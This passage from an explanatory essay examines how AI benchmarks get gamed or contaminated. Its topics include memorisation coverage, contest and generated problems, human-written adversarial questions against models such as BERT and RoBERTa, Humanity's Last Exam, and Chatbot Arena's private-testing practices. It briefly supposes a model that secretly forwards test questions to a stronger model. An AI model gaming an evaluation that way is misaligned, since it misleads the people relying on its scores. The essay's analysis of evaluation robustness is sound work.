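Together, the two arguments imply that a system that does well on unpredictable questions must be working out at least some of its answers rather than reciting them all. Its method may still not deserve to be called reasoning.

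### The coverage calculation

A system's *coverage* is the share of an examiner's possible questions that it has stored answers to. Suppose the coverage is 90 percent, the system fails every question it has no stored answer to, and the examiner draws each question independently from the whole range. The chance of getting *n* questions right in a row is then 0.9^n, which is about 0.5 percent for 50 questions.

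| Coverage | Chance of 50 correct answers in a row | Questions needed to push that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 10^15 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 44 |
| 99% | 61% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 4,603 |
| 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

The last row describes a fixed list that has leaked. A system with all the answers passes whether the list has 50 questions or 50,000, so the test doesn't measure its ability. When the questions are new, even a lookup table with very high coverage eventually fails.

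The calculation assumes an exam that allows no mistakes, and few benchmarks are that strict. If the pass mark is 45 out of 50, the system with 90 percent coverage passes about 62 percent of the time. If the test reports a percentage, the system averages 90, which looks excellent. New questions give a fair estimate of how much of the question range a system can handle, by whatever means, but they can't guarantee a low score for a system that relies on memory. The protection comes from the size of the range, because stored answers can cover only a negligible part of a very large one.

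### When new questions are not enough

The 0.5 percent figure holds only if the questions are drawn independently. Suppose the 50 questions come in five groups of ten, each group on one topic, and the system knows every topic either completely or not at all. It then has only five chances to fail, so it passes 0.9^5, or 59 percent, of the time. An examiner who favours a few topics is therefore much easier to fool than one who asks the same number of independent questions.

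Questions that depend on each other can also help the examiner. Shieber points out that a judge who chooses new questions based on earlier answers can, in theory, make far fewer errors than one who asks at random. If a weak answer reveals where the missing 10 percent lies, one more question is enough. This is a reason to involve participants, since questions written in advance can't be adapted to the answers.

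Examiners must also use the whole range of possible questions. There may be 10^200 possible exchanges, but if most examiners ask the same few thousand things, a small table of stored answers covers nearly everything that comes up, and the test loses much of the advantage of new questions.

A harder problem is that one simple method may solve every question in the range, so a system doesn't need stored answers. There are about 8 × 10^19 ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add, far too many to memorize, but a pocket calculator can add any of them correctly. This is fine if the test is meant to measure addition, but if readers take the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning, the calculator has gamed the test without seeing any of the questions beforehand.

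Programs can use shortcuts in language too. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It could respond to sentences nobody had typed before, and it was good at fooling people in short conversations. Block suggested that a practical version of his own machine might combine a fairly small table with tricks like these. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out such a hybrid, because it applies to machines that memorize an answer to every possible query.

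A system can also pass the questions to someone else. In one of Block's examples, a man who knows nothing about chess strategy plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant to both by copying each one's moves to the other board. Similarly, a model that secretly forwarded every question to a stronger model would do as well as the stronger model on a test of new questions, so the organisers have to control what a solver can access during the test.

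Finally, outsiders have to trust whoever asked the questions. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner quietly keeps to subjects the system handles well. The transcript looks as impressive as one from a real test, and readers can't tell that the questions were predictable. They face the same problem when a developer reports good results on new questions it chose itself.

### New problems from competitions

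The coverage calculation requires new questions, but it doesn't matter who writes them. Testers have at least four ways to get them without asking the participants. The most direct is to use problems published after a model was trained. LiveBench, for example, regularly adds new problems in mathematics, programming and data analysis.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) took its problems from mathematics contests, whose organisers already check that the problems are original. The researchers ran the models within hours or days of each contest, before developers could train on the problems. By late 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

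Balunovic and colleagues used the new problems to estimate how far leaks had inflated older scores. They compared each model's results on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, an American school contest. Because one year's paper may be harder than the other's, they used human results as a guide, so that a score that put a student in the top tenth in 2025 corresponded to the score that did so in 2024. Many models did better on the 2024 paper than the human results predicted, often by 10 to 20 percent, and one small model, QwQ-Preview-32B, did better by about 40 percent.

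The comparison assumes that a harder year for students is harder for models by the same amount, which might not be true. But the same method found a much smaller gap on HMMT, a less prominent contest. Leaks explain that difference well, because problems from a better-known contest are more likely to be in the training data.

Even a new problem may resemble an older one. Using an AI search tool, the researchers found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online, compared with 1 of the 30 from HMMT. Most were easy and had little effect on the results. The leaderboard also flags any model released after a contest, because its developer could have trained it on the problems.

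The more serious limit is the supply of hard problems. In the 2025 results, the three best models averaged over 90 percent on the four contests that ask only for a final answer, and the researchers expected models to saturate such contests perhaps as early as 2026. Contests that require proofs are harder, but people have to grade the proofs, and MathArena assigns two judges to each solution.

Small contests also have wide margins of error. The leading model, GPT-5, scored 91.3 percent on 130 problems, with a published margin of 2.4 points. That margin is calculated as if the four attempts at each problem were independent. If a model tends to solve a given problem either every time or never, four attempts give little more information than one, and the margin approaches 4.9 points. The three best models scored within 1 point of one another, so the test couldn't establish which was best.

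### Unpublished research questions

Researchers can supply harder problems from their own unfinished or unpublished work. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten mathematical questions from their research that they had never shared publicly. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time while anyone could try an AI system on the questions. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, solved six of the ten within that time, according to most of the experts who assessed its work, though the experts disagreed about one of the six.

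A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has published, although it may know closely related results. But ten questions are too few to reveal much about a system's general ability. If they were a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, a score of six out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent. More questions would narrow the range, but for each one a mathematician has to find a suitable problem, solve it and keep it private, and then other experts have to check the submitted proofs. Once the solutions are public, the questions can't serve as a new test for later models.

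Publishing the questions also lets developers run the test themselves, so outsiders need some assurance that no mathematician helped the system. Google DeepMind released the original prompts and outputs for this reason. These records make the work easier to check, but they can't fully replace an independent examiner.

### Problems made by a program

A computer program can produce new questions with far less effort. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses generators for 44 kinds of task, from sorting numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The researchers estimate that every task has more than 10^15 possible problems. Other software works out the answers, and if a problem has several correct solutions, the benchmark accepts any of them. This avoids many of the faulty answer keys found in SWE-bench.

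If a task has 10^15 possible problems, a training collection of 10^12 problems would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular new one. For two of the tasks, the paper's examples guarantee only a little over 10^12 possible problems, so the same calculation can't show that a match is unlikely. But a real collection would hardly contain that many puzzles of one type, so the risk from exact copies is still small in practice.

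A large number of possible problems doesn't mean the problems differ much. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the program chooses letters to label the three pegs. There are 15,600 ways to do this, which multiplies the number of problems by that amount without making any of them harder or requiring a new idea. A model that has learned the general method can solve them all. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, and claim protection only against memorizing exact problems. They regard learning a general strategy as the ability they want to measure.

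The 2025 models had not learned those strategies well. They solved 80 to 90 percent of small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles but fewer than 10 percent of standard 9 × 9 ones. GPT-5 had the best result on the hardest group of tasks, 71.7 percent, using tools such as code execution. Without tools, its accuracy across all the tasks fell by 16.8 percent. A sharp drop on larger puzzles is good evidence that a model hasn't mastered the method, and a generator can test for that drop by making the puzzles bigger.

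Models that scored over 90 percent on benchmarks such as GSM8K reached only about 50 percent on the researchers' tasks. The researchers describe these tasks as equivalent and draw a more ambitious conclusion, that the older scores exaggerate reasoning ability. But Sudoku and similar puzzles are a different kind of problem from the school mathematics in GSM8K, so a model could do worse on them without having memorized anything.

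Generators also have a practical weakness. Each starts from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same problems. Srivastava and colleagues used the seed 42 in all their experiments so that others could reproduce the results, and they published their software. Anyone can therefore regenerate those problems, with their answers, and train on them, so a generator with a known seed is no harder to game than a fixed test set. Organisers can avoid this by choosing the seed at random after developers have submitted their models, and publishing it afterwards.

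### Games

In a game, the rules are fixed but the players' choices create situations that nobody could list in advance. There are about 2.8 trillion ways to deal a two-player hand of Texas Hold'em poker, even before any betting. Kaggle's Game Arena sets models against each other in games such as chess, while clembench uses conversational games, such as describing a word without saying it. A separate project, GameArena, has people play with models, but it offers only three games, a range that Srivastava and colleagues criticize as narrow.

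*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a guessing game as well as on poker. In the guessing game, the model reads a short, puzzling story and has up to 20 turns to find the explanation. On each turn it can either propose a solution or ask a yes-or-no question of a judge, which is another language model that has the answer. No model could explain any of the 46 stories without asking questions. When they could ask, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 (30.4 percent), and the weakest model, Qwen3-max, solved two.

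The zero scores suggest that none of the models had memorized the explanations. But the 46 stories are a fixed set, so a later model that had seen the explanations in training could give the right one on its first turn, even though every conversation is different. To prevent this, an interactive test needs new hidden answers as well as new conversations.

Chess and poker have no answer key to leak, but players can learn a strategy that works in nearly every situation. The clearest example is the Trust Game, also in *Interactive Benchmarks*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gains 2 points. If only one betrays, the betrayer gains 3 and the other loses 1. If both betray, neither gains anything. A program can't foresee how an unknown opponent will play, but it can do well with one rule: cooperate first, then copy the opponent's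 last move. It earns 2 points a round with a partner who always cooperates, and loses only 1 point in total to one who always betrays.

Good strategies for chess and poker are far more complicated, and a model that has learned one really is better at the game. But a developer can have a model practise a known game millions of times. A high rating then shows skill at that game, and other tests are needed to find out whether it carries over to anything else.

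Unlike the other three approaches, games nevertheless have an opponent who can look for weaknesses and exploit them. A chess player can do this only with legal moves. If participants write the questions, as in the duels where models set each other problems, they can target any weakness they find, in any subject the rules allow. But nobody has checked beforehand that the question is fair or that its answer is correct, a protection that contest organisers and problem generators provide.

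## What happened when people wrote questions to defeat a model?

Before models could write problems for each other, researchers asked people to write questions that a model would get wrong. The model answered each question at once, and the writer earned a reward if the answer was wrong. Other people then checked that the question was fair, because a question nobody can answer reveals little about the model. The writer saw every answer and could adapt the next question to it, as Turing's interrogator could.

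### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a short passage and judges whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

Each writer received a passage and one of the three answers, and had to write a statement that fitted the answer but would mislead the model. The writer immediately saw the probability the model gave each answer. If the model was right, the writer could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people judged the statement and a third settled any disagreement. Writers earned a bonus for each model error that the checkers confirmed.

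One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither".

After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the collected statements and made it the next opponent. The opponents were BERT and RoBERTa, leading language models of the time.

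| Round | Opponent | Statements with a confirmed failure | Average attempts per passage | Average time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources. Confirmed failures fell to 6.9 percent on passages from Wikipedia, which the earlier rounds had used. The models were getting harder to fool, but paid members of the public could still fool them in about five minutes.

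Nie and colleagues suggest that the failure rate is itself a useful measure of a model, as long as the writers stay equally skilled and the passages equally hard. They also built a test set for other models from each round, using only confirmed failures. Most criticism of the method concerns this step, which turns the live contest back into a fixed test.

### Dynabench and a game with points

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public website where researchers could run such contests. It began with four tasks: language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. The share of examples with a confirmed failure ranged from 33 percent for inference to 44 percent for hate speech, but these rates aren't comparable because the tasks used different models and interfaces. The paper *longhorns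 at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a contest on the site in which each team wrote 100 reading questions, and the team with the highest rate of confirmed failures won.

A high failure rate could mean that the model is weak or that the questions are hard for anyone. Human scores would help distinguish the two, but *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that most Dynabench tasks didn't report them.

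The method was also more expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for examples in two conventional datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, because more attempts to fool them would fail, but argued that the questions might stay useful for longer.

Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022), in *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, made the writing cheaper by turning it into a game. Players wrote yes-or-no questions or claims, such as "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese", and earned points as follows:

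- A question that the model got wrong earned 5 points, plus 4 for using a suggested topic and 4 for using a suggested phrase, such as "is capable of".
- A question that the model got right earned 3 points for the effort.
- A question that failed the quality check cost 3 points, and one where the checkers settled on a different answer from the player's cost 2.

Players received $4.40 for every 300 points, so the best possible question was worth 19 cents. The 2-point penalty was meant to discourage players from falsely claiming that the model was wrong, but by itself it looks too small. Unless the game also took back the original reward, a player who used both suggestions and lied would earn 13 points and lose 2, while an honest player would get 3. But a lie would mostly have wasted money rather than spoiled the data, because the final answer came from the checkers.

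Small changes to the game affected the questions. When players could see how often they beat the model, their success rate rose from 26.8 to 35 percent. When the game began to show players their rejected questions, the checkers agreed with them 4.8 percentage points more often, but the questions became easier. The best model's accuracy on new questions rose from 66 to almost 70 percent, apparently because players avoided anything that might confuse the checkers.

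Talmor and colleagues kept 14,343 of the 144,682 questions. People answered 94.1 percent of them correctly, and the best model answered 70.2 percent. GPT-3, without special training for the task, answered 52.9 percent correctly, little better than chance. Although 2,537 people played, 55 of them wrote more than 85 percent of the final set.

### Bias against the writers' opponent

Suppose models A and B each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, but their mistakes are unrelated. Writers then write 1,000 questions to defeat A, and the researchers keep the 100 that A gets wrong. On those 100 questions, A scores zero and B scores about 90 percent, although neither model is better. If B instead resembles A and gets half of those questions wrong, it scores 50 percent. The score therefore depends partly on how much a model differs from the one the writers were trying to beat.

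Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A developer could top the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer, for example by avoiding the training data used for the model that the questions were written to defeat. Bowman and Dahl also worry that keeping only the questions the original model fails removes questions about what it does well. If it handles negation well, few questions about negation remain, and a later model that is bad at negation scores only slightly lower as a result.

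The results of Adversarial NLI show this bias. On the third round's test set, RoBERTa scored 20.4 percent after training on the first two rounds. BERT scored 33.4 percent with nearly the same training, although RoBERTa was the better model on ordinary inference tests. BERT's score was no better than guessing, and RoBERTa's was worse because the researchers had picked the questions that RoBERTa got wrong.

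Nie and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the low RoBERTa scores. In the later rounds, writers faced several copies of RoBERTa trained from different random starting points, and the program picked one at random for each turn. Since scores still fell below chance, the writers must have found weaknesses that the copies shared. This is good evidence that the writers weren't just exploiting the quirks of a single copy, but it doesn't address bias against RoBERTa models in general.

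In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem on a larger scale. They used four existing benchmarks instead of hiring writers, and had a program remove the questions that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with 18 models. On one of the inference benchmarks, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model.

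The filtering also changed how the models ranked, and the new ranking depended on which model did the filtering. A model typically dropped several places when the researchers filtered the questions against it, and none rose, though the weakest models had no room to fall. Some of the reshuffling was probably luck, since a few correct answers can change the order when all the scores lie between 35 and 45 percent, but luck doesn't explain why models did worse on questions filtered against themselves.

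Phang and colleagues had much less evidence about human-written questions, because people had written questions to defeat only two of the models in their study. They still advise researchers to test many models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model it targeted.

Defenders of the method have several remedies. Kiela and colleagues recommend that writers face a mixture of differently designed models, and that researchers keep the questions from every round and also use good fixed tests. They concede that no mixture can represent models that don't exist yet. *WinoGAViL* (2022), a game about associations between words and pictures, gives writers only one chance to trick the model, so they can't keep adjusting a question until it fits one model's weakness. Talmor and colleagues retrained their opponent five times during the game, so a trick that had worked could stop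 working after the model was retrained.

The results of that game also suggest that the bias needn't ruin a test. The players wrote questions to defeat a version of RoBERTa, but the questions were also difficult for much larger models of other designs. As the opponent improved, the best of those models' score on the new questions also fell, from 74 to 66 percent. This wouldn't have happened if the players had only exploited RoBERTa's peculiarities.

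Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest occasional live competitions to measure how hard it is to write valid questions that defeat each of several systems. Because people would try to beat every system, none would gain an advantage from being unlike the one the questions were written to defeat. The organisers would have to make sure that the writers put equal skill and effort into defeating each system.

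### Questions that defeat people too

Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong also selects for faulty questions. As the model improves, faulty questions make up a growing share of its failures, and therefore of any test built only from those failures. If 5 percent of the submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key and the model answers 90 percent of the sound ones correctly, about a third of the questions that researchers keep will be faulty unless someone checks them.

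Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger models left more questions on which the original human judges had disagreed. Those questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. But careful checking can keep the problem small. In Adversarial NLI, an expert examined 500 examples from each round and considered only 3 or 4 percent ambiguous or debatable.

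Trivia competitions give writers another reason to be fair, because their rivals have to answer the questions. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber ran two rounds of such a competition, described in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024). Twelve teams wrote 399 questions. After editing, 184 of them went to eight human teams and four computer systems, including ChatGPT.

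Of the 184 questions, 163 stumped all four systems. This is hard to reconcile with the 40 percent accuracy that the paper gives for ChatGPT, though that figure may refer to a different set of questions. But 73 of the 163 also stumped every human team. Some of those were probably just hard trivia, such as the colour Real Madrid wore in the 2017 Champions League final (purple), so they show little about what people can do that machines can't.

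### When writers could use language models too

The competition took place in 2023, when language models had become harder to fool but could also help people write questions. Many writers had access to ChatGPT, and the researchers expected them to use it. As a writer typed, the software showed answers from two small language models and passages found by a search system. It also highlighted the words that most influenced an answer, so the writer could see which clue had given the answer away and rephrase it.

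Sung and colleagues found that people trying to defeat a model could still write good questions, but sometimes resorted to vague or subjective ones. The answer to one question was a film about "one of the most popular and well-known icons in video games". Of the questions from trivia experts, 57 percent were acceptable, compared with 38 percent of those from college students.

Nearly all the questions (97 percent) defeated the search system, and ChatGPT got about two-thirds of those wrong. This is weak evidence that the software helped, because no comparison group wrote questions without it.

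Even a fair question could defeat a model just because the model lacked a recent fact that a search could supply, rather than because it couldn't reason. ChatGPT, for example, named Brad Pitt when asked which actor had stood up for his wife with a famous slap at an awards show. It correctly named Will Smith when the researchers gave it relevant passages from Wikipedia.

### AdvScore

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called AdvScore to reward better questions. A question scores highly if skilled people can answer it, skilled models tend to get it wrong, and the results separate strong participants from weak ones.

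The calculation starts from *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to estimate how hard questions are and how skilled the people answering them are. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the participant's skill and θ the question's difficulty. This resembles the Elo formula, with the question in place of an opponent. The extra number, γ, describes how sharply the question separates skill levels. If γ is near zero, experts do hardly better than beginners, as might happen with an ambiguous question. The researchers estimate all three numbers from the answers of people and models, and then calculate

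AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above their own group's average. The penalty δ measures how much the best people's chances of success vary from person to person, which the researchers treat as a sign of ambiguity. The bonus κ rewards questions that separate skill levels well. It equals 1 − e^(−γ), so it rises from 0 towards 1 as γ grows. If models do better than people, μ and the whole score are negative.

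One question asked which play you get if you "take away four from a group including Barnard and Smith". Barnard and Smith belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of American colleges, and taking four from seven leaves three, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. None of the facts is obscure, but the solver has to see how they fit together. The question scored 0.27. With typical values for the other parts of the formula (δ = 0.08 and κ = 0.93), this score implies a skilled person was about 15 percentage points more likely than a skilled model to answer correctly.

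The researchers' own dataset, AdvQA, averaged a score of 0.31. An older trivia dataset, TrickMe, scored 0.13, and two other datasets scored below zero, meaning models did better on them than people did. When the researchers added newer models year by year from 2020 to 2024, AdvQA's score fell the least.

AdvQA's lead may be partly due to who answered the questions. Its human participants included teams of trivia experts, whereas only online workers answered Bamboogle, the lowest-scoring dataset. Stronger participants raise μ even if the questions are no better. The ambiguity penalty is also mild, reducing a score by at most a third because δ can't exceed 0.5. Editors and players removed many poor questions before the researchers calculated any scores, so the formula supplemented human judgement.

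### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known successor to these experiments is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from academic experts. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, as general-knowledge tests became too easy. The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, but they dropped the continuing contest. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes one question that requires the number of paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird, and another that requires a translation from ancient Palmyrene script.

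Before freezing the exam, the organisers removed errors that readers had reported in return for rewards. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives the final total as 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, the best at launch | 8.3% |
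| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | 26.6% |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% |

The o1 and Gemini figures come from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which also reports that human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields. Fortune (2025) reported the deep research result, and the last score is from LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

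The scores at launch were low largely because the questions had been chosen after similar models failed them, so 8.3 percent was a poor estimate of o1's expert knowledge. The rise in the following month is also hard to interpret, because deep research could search the web. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes published rankings for often leaving out systems with tools, or mixing results on the full exam with results on its text-only questions. Even so, the later rise to 64.7 percent is too large for such differences to explain easily.

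Wrong answers in the key were another problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an earlier version of the organisers' paper, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Selecting questions that models fail would make such a high share more likely, even if most of the experts were careful. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, which was the same kind of repair that SWE-bench had needed.

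Researchers still look for questions that are easy for people and hard for models, but good ones have become scarce. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents 544 simple prompts on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, and most of the remaining errors involved images. Someone trying to defeat such a model with an easy question may now have to ask it many times.

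## Can a leaderboard built on the public's own questions be gamed?

Adversarial NLI paid people to write questions that a model would get wrong. Chatbot Arena lets anyone ask two models anything and then choose the better answer. The site needs no answer key, so it can cover requests with no single right answer, such as a birthday poem or a polite complaint. But the ranking depends on the voters' judgement and on the rules that decide which models they see.

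### From a question to a ranking

The site picks the two models at random and reveals their names only after the visitor votes. It calls each contest a *battle* and turns the votes into Bradley–Terry ratings. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data come only from people who chose to use the site and to vote.

The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later took the name LMArena, and announced its present name, Arena, in January 2026. The policy page of LMArena (2025) listed over 3 million votes on more than 400 models. By September 2026, one model had 72,099 votes on the main text leaderboard. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualized revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the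 company's valuation in October 2026 as $3.1 billion.

The design prevents several kinds of gaming. Stored answers help little because most questions are new and there is no answer key to leak. Developers can't restrict the test to subjects their model handles well, because strangers choose the questions. Hiding the models' names also keeps voters from voting for a company just because they like it.

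The leading models are so close, however, that even a small distortion can change their order. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, shows Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 points and the rest of the top ten at 1,492 or more. By the Elo formula, a model with a 15-point lead should win about 52 percent of battles.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 3 in every 100,000 votes could change which model came first. The method searches for the most influential votes, so a random loss of the same size would rarely matter. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert voters and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

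### Private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed investigation of the platform's rules. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Cohere, combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Cohere had models on the leaderboard, and the study began when the researchers noticed that one Cohere model was appearing in fewer battles than expected.

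The researchers found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions of their models under code names. To learn who had made these versions, they collected 5,800 battles from the site and asked the anonymous models. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, all in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker.

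A developer could see the score of every version and publish only the best, which tends to inflate a rating, as it does on a fixed test. The researchers tried this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

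LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two scores that differ only by chance will publish the higher one. The gap between the two different versions is slightly larger than chance would normally produce given their margins of error, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

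The two sides also disagree about how much private testing can raise a score. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place, and about 100 points from only 10 in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

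The estimates disagree partly because the simulation describes versions that differ in strength, while the operators' figure covers only the luck in selecting a high score. With margins as wide as those in Cohere's test of identical copies, the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 21 points on average from luck alone. Even 11 points is most of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

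LMArena argued that private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if the chosen version is better and customers receive the same one. It doesn't justify publishing a lucky score, or choosing a version because it appeals to voters without being more useful.

### Who appears in battles, and who sees the questions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found large differences in how often models appeared. On their busiest days, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with at most 3.3 percent for models from Reka, a small startup. The platform's founders had proposed giving more battles to pairs whose results were still uncertain, but the researchers found no evidence that the site did so. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant.

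Appearing more often narrows a model's margin of error but doesn't by itself raise its rating. The bigger advantage is the data its developer can collect. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it, while one whose model runs on another company's computers could request only 20 percent of the data from its battles. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. Private tests add to this advantage. When Cohere tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

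The operators disputed a figure of 8.8 percent for open models and gave 40.9 percent instead. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper reports 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models such as Llama separately. Together the two groups make up 38.6 percent, close to the operators' figure.

Removing models can distort the ranking too. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47 names. This matters because visitors' questions change. Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian but was removed in 2023 could not win any of the later battles in Russian.

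A simulation showed how removing one model could affect the rankings of the others. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task but only 20 percent of the time on another. The simulated visitors began by asking mostly about the task that suited B, then gradually moved to the other. When D was removed before the change, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, and the order of all four models changed. The researchers designed the example to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how far off the real rankings were.

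### Training on the visitors' questions

To test whether access to visitors' questions helps a developer score higher, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. The first copy's training examples included no Arena data, while Arena battles made up 30 percent of the second's and 70 percent of the third's. Each copy answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's team had built from visitors' questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

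| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly, so the researchers concluded that the training had produced a narrow improvement.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112 percent gain on the live site. The paper's defence is that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6 percent correlation with the site's human rankings. But a correlation among models trained in the usual ways may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

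MMLU is also a poor check on whether the improvement was narrow. A model can become much better at conversation without learning new facts, so the Arena data may have improved the model's answers to ordinary people everywhere. Open-ended questions from another source would have been a better test. The experiment does show that training on past questions from the site can help a model answer similar ones. Some are even identical, since 7.3 percent of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

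### What changed afterwards

The operators denied giving large companies special treatment. They said they had published their policy on private tests in March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including image models. The researchers believed that only some developers knew about private testing, since they had found no private models from universities. Both could be right, because companies that know about an open policy and have many versions to test still benefit more from it.

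*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five main recommendations. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, follow only some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private version | Developers receive these scores privately and may withdraw a version |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as the system's capacity allows |
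| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; Arena may retire a model that is outdated, unavailable or worse than cheaper ones |
| Give more battles to pairs with uncertain results | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena can adjust them |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list |

The platform also made changes of its own. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 the rating formula has given less weight to battles involving models that appear often, to reduce the distortion from unequal sampling. Since September 2025, a privately tested model has carried a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes after release. These votes gradually correct a lucky score, but the label doesn't show how many other versions the developer tried.

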